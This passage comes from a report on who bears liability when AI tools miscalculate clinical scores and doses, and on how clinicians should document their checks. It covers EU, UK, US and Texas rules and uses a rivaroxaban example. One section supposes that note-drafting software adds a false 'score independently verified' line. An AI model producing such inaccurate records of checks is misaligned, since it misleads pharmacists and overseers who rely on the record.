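A product's regulatory status does not determine who pays for an injury. A developer can be negligent even if its product is not a medical device, and certification does not prove that a particular dose was right.

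### Product liability in Europe from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, would let the man sue the developer without proving that it was careless. He would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software however the customer receives it, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) confirms that the directive covers software for diagnosis and treatment.

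The main dispute will probably be whether a wrong dose proves that the product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer of a general chatbot could argue that nobody can expect it to be right every time. That argument would be much weaker for a hospital dosing tool that ignored a patient's weight from last week and used one from two years ago.

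The directive also makes some facts easier to prove. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that courts can order a developer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the developer can challenge the presumption. These rules would help the man find out why the model used the old weight, but they might not help him prove that the extra 5 mg caused the bleed. He would still have to show that the link was likely, and 20% is well short of that.

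The new EU product liability rules originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, but a correction added those placed on the market that day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules could soon cover many older medical chatbots.

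Each of the 27 member states has to put the directive into national law, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. In November, Eversheds Sutherland listed only Hungary and Croatia, and placed Lithuania among the countries still working on it. Lithuania's parliament had adopted its law in June, to take effect on December 9, which may explain the difference. In early December, Matheson reported that Ireland still expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft law.

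These delays matter because a directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law implements it. In a country that misses the deadline, the man might have to rely on the old rules, though judges there should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive does not make doctors liable without fault. The EU had planned a separate law to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

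Great Britain still uses its Consumer Protection Act of 1987. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed that the act treat software and AI systems as products. The commission's *Product liability* gives January 14, 2027, as the deadline for responses and late 2027 as the date for the final report, so any change is some way off. Northern Ireland has to follow the EU directive, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

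### What vendors' terms say about checking

Developers' terms often make users responsible for verifying output. In the consumer terms it introduced in December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and prohibited them from using output about a person to make medical decisions about that person. Taken literally, that prohibition would rule out asking ChatGPT for the man's dose and acting on the answer. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies also barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Companies change their terms often, and contracts with hospitals can differ, so a hospital should read the version it signed.

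Such terms help a developer argue that the doctor knew about the risk. But the patient never agreed to them, and under the new EU directive a developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The terms matter more between the hospital and the developer, because they may decide whether a hospital that has paid compensation can recover any of it from the developer.

Marketing can weaken a disclaimer. Doximity has promoted its built-in calculators as removing the need for "second-guessing". If a company advertised a tool that way while telling doctors in its terms to check every result, a patient's lawyer could argue that the advertising had encouraged doctors to skip the check.

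### Whether it is fair to blame the clinician

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against legal claims, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could become the "liability sink" for AI errors, according to WireByte's *AI in Healthcare* (2026). The society has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but its concern is reasonable. Doctors don't design the model, often can't inspect it and may not have chosen it. Clinicians are also poor at noticing wrong advice by reading it. If they take all the blame, developers and hospitals have less reason to prevent errors.

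The usual reply is that a doctor can recalculate a score. A doctor can work out a patient's clearance from the record without needing to spot the model's mistake, but may have nothing to check against when an AI system finds a faint shadow on a scan.

This reply is convincing for a routine prescription, but only if the doctor has the patient's record, a reliable calculator and enough time. It fails if the hospital's software doesn't show the inputs, and it doesn't cover triage levels or patients whom a pipeline wrongly leaves off a list. Even a careful check will miss some errors, and the law requires only reasonable care.

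Several existing rules and proposals would spread the liability. A hospital's duty to treat patients safely gives the patient one clear party to sue, and the hospital can then seek a contribution from others at fault. The Law Commission has proposed a presumption of defect that developers could rebut, and a way to share the risk when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. Reed Smith advises companies to review who compensates whom under their software contracts, and a hospital could negotiate for the vendor to cover losses from errors in the calculator or in the software's reading of the record.

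It is fairest to hold each party responsible for the errors it could reasonably have prevented. The doctor should be responsible for a dose that a two-minute calculation would have corrected, provided the hospital allowed those two minutes and supplied a working calculator. The hospital should be responsible for missing time, hidden inputs and untested tools, and the developer for faults that neither the doctor nor the hospital could reasonably have found. The doctor would still be responsible in the original case, because last week's weight was in the record.

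## Recording the check in the clinical record

Suppose the 78-year-old man's doctor recalculates his creatinine clearance, finds that the model used an old weight, and prescribes 15 mg of rivaroxaban. A month later, a pharmacist reviews his drugs. The record contains only "rivaroxaban 15 mg once daily", and the latest laboratory report shows an eGFR of 69. The pharmacist might well think the dose is too low and ask for 20 mg. A line giving his creatinine clearance, the weight used and the date would have explained the dose.

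Such an entry also lets the next clinician repeat the calculation when the man's weight or creatinine changes, and it records the doctor's reasons in case a medical board or court asks for them. If the hospital discovers that the tool tends to use old weights, staff can search the entries for other patients who may have the wrong dose.

### What to write down

The examples in the table are for the man's rivaroxaban dose.

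| What to record | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with dates and units | 62 kg, Nov 5; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, Nov 10 | Others can repeat the calculation and see when a value is out of date |
| Calculator and version | Cockcroft-Gault with actual weight; hospital calculator 3.2 | Two versions of a formula can give different results |
| Model's result | 56.4 mL/min, 20 mg | The department can't measure the model's errors without it |
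| Checked result | 48.5 mL/min | Later clinicians need to know which number to trust |
| Difference and cause | 7.9 mL/min; model used a weight from 2024 | The same fault may affect other patients |
| Decision | 15 mg once daily | The reader can see what the doctor did with the number |
| Person and time | Dr. A. Lee, Nov 12, 10:55 | Colleagues know whom to ask and which results were available |
| Model name and version, if known | Hospital chatbot, version not shown | A fault may affect only one version |

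For a points score, the inputs are the items. The entry should include items that scored zero if they could have changed the decision. Otherwise, when diabetes isn't listed, a reader can't tell whether the patient doesn't have it or nobody checked.

Many chatbots don't display their exact version, and chatbots can misstate it when asked. When the version isn't displayed, it is better to write "version not shown" and rely on the date.

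### Two sample entries and a poor one

If the model and the check agree on the man's stroke score, a few lines are enough:

> Nov 12, 2026, 10:40. CHA2DS2-VA (ESC 2024) = 3: age 78 (2), treated hypertension (1). No heart failure, diabetes, previous stroke or vascular disease in the record or when asked. Calculated from the record before opening the hospital chatbot's answer (version not shown), which was also 3, with the same items. Treatment threshold is 2. Plan: start anticoagulant. Dr. A. Lee

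The entry for the rivaroxaban dose is longer because the results differed:

> Nov 12, 2026, 10:55. Rivaroxaban for atrial fibrillation: 15 mg once daily with evening meal. Creatinine clearance 48.5 mL/min (Cockcroft-Gault, actual weight, hospital calculator 3.2). Male, 78; 62 kg on Nov 5; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL on Nov 10, same in August. Hospital chatbot (version not shown) gave 56.4 mL/min and 20 mg because it used 72 kg from an October 2024 letter. Difference 7.9 mL/min, across the US label's cutoff of 50. Reported to safety team. Told patient about the AI tool. Dr. A. Lee

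A colleague can repeat the calculation in the second entry without opening another page. The August creatinine shows that the patient's kidney function was steady, which the equation assumes. The correct dose and clearance come first, so a hurried reader is less likely to use 56.4 by mistake.

A poor entry might consist of three words:

> AI score reviewed.

The entry doesn't identify the score, its value or what the doctor compared it with. A doctor could truthfully write it after taking the current weight from the record and getting 48.5, after glancing at 56.4 and finding it plausible, or after copying 72 kg into a website and getting 56.4 again. The entry therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the result independently, and the next clinician would have to start from the beginning.

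### When a short entry is enough

If the calculator is part of the record system and saves its inputs, the doctor can write just the result, the decision and "matches chatbot". A doctor who used only a calculator doesn't need to mention AI. For NEWS2, the observation chart already contains the measurements and times, so the nurse can add the total, the oxygen scale and the response. In an emergency, staff can write the entry after starting treatment.

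More detail is worthwhile after a mismatch, when the result is close to an action threshold, or when the doctor departs from the drug label. Adding it for every score would waste time. In the earlier example of a clinic that spends 200 minutes checking 100 scores, one extra minute of writing per score would add 100 minutes. Long entries also make it harder for the next doctor to find the creatinine value.

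### What belongs in the system logs

The note should contain what a clinician needs to understand the decision. The hospital's software can log the exact question, the full reply, the values that the model sent to a calculator, and the versions of the model and calculator. The supplier needs these details to reproduce a fault, but they would clutter a patient's notes. The time of the entry is usually enough to match the note to the log.

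A log can show that the model sent 72 kg to the calculator. It can't show that the doctor later looked at the scales and asked the man about his weight, so it doesn't replace the note. If a doctor uses a chatbot through a personal account, the hospital has no log, and the note may be the only evidence of what the chatbot answered. (The doctor may also have broken privacy rules by entering the patient's details.)

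Hospitals also have to decide how long to keep these logs. The QRISK2 fault in SystmOne went unnoticed for about seven years, so a hospital that deletes its logs after a few months might be unable to trace a similar fault.

### Scores copied into later notes

Suppose the doctor pastes the chatbot's 56.4 mL/min into the note before checking it and forgets to remove it. A colleague copies the note at the next visit, and another copies it into a discharge letter. The figure now appears in the record three times and looks well established, although nobody has checked it. A language model given the record may also repeat it.

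A correct result can become wrong over time. If the man took apixaban instead and weighed 60 kg when he turned 80, his full dose would then be too high. A doctor who reads "5 mg twice daily: age 78, 62 kg, creatinine 1.1" can see that the dose needs another look, but couldn't tell that from "apixaban dose checked".

The simplest precaution is to leave unchecked scores out of the note. If a doctor has to include one, it should be labelled "from chatbot, not checked". Later notes can link to the original entry instead of repeating it, and anyone who needs the score for a new decision should recalculate it. If staff find a wrong score, they should add a dated correction and keep the original visible, because someone may already have acted on it.

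### Recording a check that nobody made

A template could add "score independently verified" to every note, whether or not the doctor checked the score. Software that drafts notes from a conversation could also add the phrase, since it sounds like a normal part of a careful note. The doctor may then sign the note without noticing it.

A false record of a check is more dangerous than no record, because a pharmacist who would otherwise recalculate the dose may decide not to. It also makes the department's figures inaccurate and can raise doubts about the honesty of someone who made an ordinary mistake. The line about checking should therefore stay blank until the person who did the check fills it in, and "Not checked" should be an acceptable answer.

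Even an honest statement can suggest a more thorough check than the person made. Westbrook and colleagues, for example, found that nurses' double checks were rarely independent. "Weight and creatinine read from record" describes an action and is harder to write by habit than "double-checked".

### US federal rules on decision support

US and British rules cover medical records and some AI tools, but none seems to specify what a doctor must write about a calculated score.

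The closest US federal rules apply to clinical record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that from January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the tool. These included its funding, intended patients, known risks, training data and validation.

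ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025 and has now done so. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026, and that it takes effect on December 28. The rule also drops the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools.

ONC's reasons include developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. The hospital staff who choose the tool still need validation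 data, even if doctors rarely read it during a clinic.

The change has little effect on one patient's entry. The source attributes described the tool in general, so software could comply without showing which weight it had used for this man. A chatbot open in a separate browser window was never part of the certified software.

Certified systems must still let users send feedback on evidence-based tools, but this requirement doesn't cover predictive ones, according to Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*. ONC also kept its privacy and security criteria, including the one for audit reports, which help in tracing errors. The proposal would have removed that criterion (Holland & Knight, 2026). US privacy law also requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data. Neither the audit criterion nor the privacy law guarantees that a hospital can see the values a model sent to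 a calculator.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to require validation results, notice of each new model version and a log of the inputs. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements because many of the removed functions will now depend on contracts and market expectations. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new transparency requirements.

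### The Texas laws

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record. They must act within the scope of their license, review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients that they use AI. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, or $250,000 if the violator used health information for financial gain.

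The bill that the Texas Legislature first considered would have required practitioners to make sure that all information from AI was accurate for the patient before entering it in the record. The final act refers only to reviewing "records created with artificial intelligence". The doctor clearly has to review the man's note if a chatbot drafts it, but it is less clear that AI "created" the record if the doctor types the note and includes one number from a chatbot.

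The act also requires decision tools within the record to include the patient's sex as recorded at birth. Sex affects creatinine clearance, eGFR and CHA2DS2-VASc, so an entry for any of these should state the sex used in the calculation. CHA2DS2-VA doesn't use sex, and the act doesn't specify how the requirement applies to such a score.

A second Texas law, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires providers to clearly disclose their use of AI in diagnosis or treatment when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from the medical liability insurer TMLT, adds that federal privacy rules still apply. S.B. 1188 doesn't require doctors to record the disclosure, but a doctor who does can later show that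 it took place.

### Professional and hospital guidance

Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to keep clear, accurate and timely records. It advises them to usually include relevant findings, decisions, treatments, and who made the record and when, in proportionate detail. A dose recorded without a reason would meet this standard poorly, whether or not a model suggested it. In the United States, the entry for the 15 mg dose would help the doctor give the explanation that the Federation of State Medical Boards expects.

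In its 2025 guidance on software that drafts consultation notes, NHS England expects clinicians to review the drafts, which would include any scores in them, but it gives no separate procedure for recalculating a score. DCB0160, an English safety standard, requires health organizations to assess the risks of software they introduce and keep a log of hazards. "Model uses outdated weight" would belong in that log, with the hospital's plan for preventing it.

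In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends regular tests that compare AI outputs with known values, and more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions. Its monitoring advice covers how a tool performs and does not address the wording of a patient's notes. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as voluntary and nonbinding.

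### How a department can use the entries

Staff have to record matches as well as mismatches, because the mismatch rate is the number of mismatches divided by the number of checks. Suppose a department records 400 checks in three months and finds 26 mismatches, a rate of 6.5%. Staff trace 18 to errors by the model and 8 to errors in their own recalculations. The model's observed error rate is 18 ÷ 400 = 4.5%, but the true rate is probably higher because the check misses some errors.

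The 95% confidence interval for the mismatch rate runs from about 4.5% to 9.4%. If there are 34 mismatches in the next 400 checks, the increase could easily be due to chance. An increase to 50 would be much harder to explain by chance, and the dates and versions in the entries could show whether it began with a software update. The department should separately count mismatches that crossed an action threshold.

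A very low mismatch rate also deserves attention. If 5% of scores are wrong and a doctor catches 90% of the errors, the chance of recording no mismatches in 100 checks is about 1% (0.955^100). The model may have improved, or the doctor may be copying its inputs. To find out which, a colleague can independently check a random sample of the entries, including matches, and count how many contain enough information to repeat the calculation.

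Mismatches that could have harmed a patient belong in the hospital's incident reporting system even if someone caught them in time. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating unsafe AI recommendations like other patient safety events. They also encourage hospitals to send de-identified reports to an independent safety organization so that others can learn of the fault. If the tool is a regulated device, the report can also go to the FDA.

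The hospital then has to find other patients the fault may have affected. If the entries store the calculator, model and version in searchable fields, staff can list everyone whose score came from the faulty version and recalculate those scores.
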